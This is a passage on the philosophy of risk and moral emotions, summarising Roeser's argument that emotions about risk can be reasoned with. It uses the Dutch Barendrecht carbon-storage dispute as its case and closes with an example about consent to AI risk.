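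Madeleine Hayenhjelm, another philosopher, objects that emotions are most trustworthy when people can see the situation in front of them, which is seldom true of decisions about risk. When people react to a description, their feelings depend partly on how it is worded. Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, replies that emotions can also help people think about complex and distant situations, but that emotions are fallible and people should check them against facts, logic and other points of view.

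Roeser wants officials to ask what lies behind people's emotions before accepting or dismissing them. When the Dutch government planned to store carbon dioxide under the town of Barendrecht, experts told worried residents that there was no risk, and others dismissed the residents as emotional. Opposition grew so strong that the government moved the project to Groningen. People objected there too, and politicians dropped the project without properly debating its merits. Roeser thinks that both dismissing the residents and giving in to them came from assuming that emotions can't be reasoned with.

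On Roeser's account, a person who is angry that a few companies are exposing her to a risk of death may have noticed a real injustice, since nobody asked for her consent. She can make that complaint whether the risk is 2% or 20%. The complaint would be much weaker if the risk were one in a billion, and she needs evidence about AI to find out whether the risk is that small.
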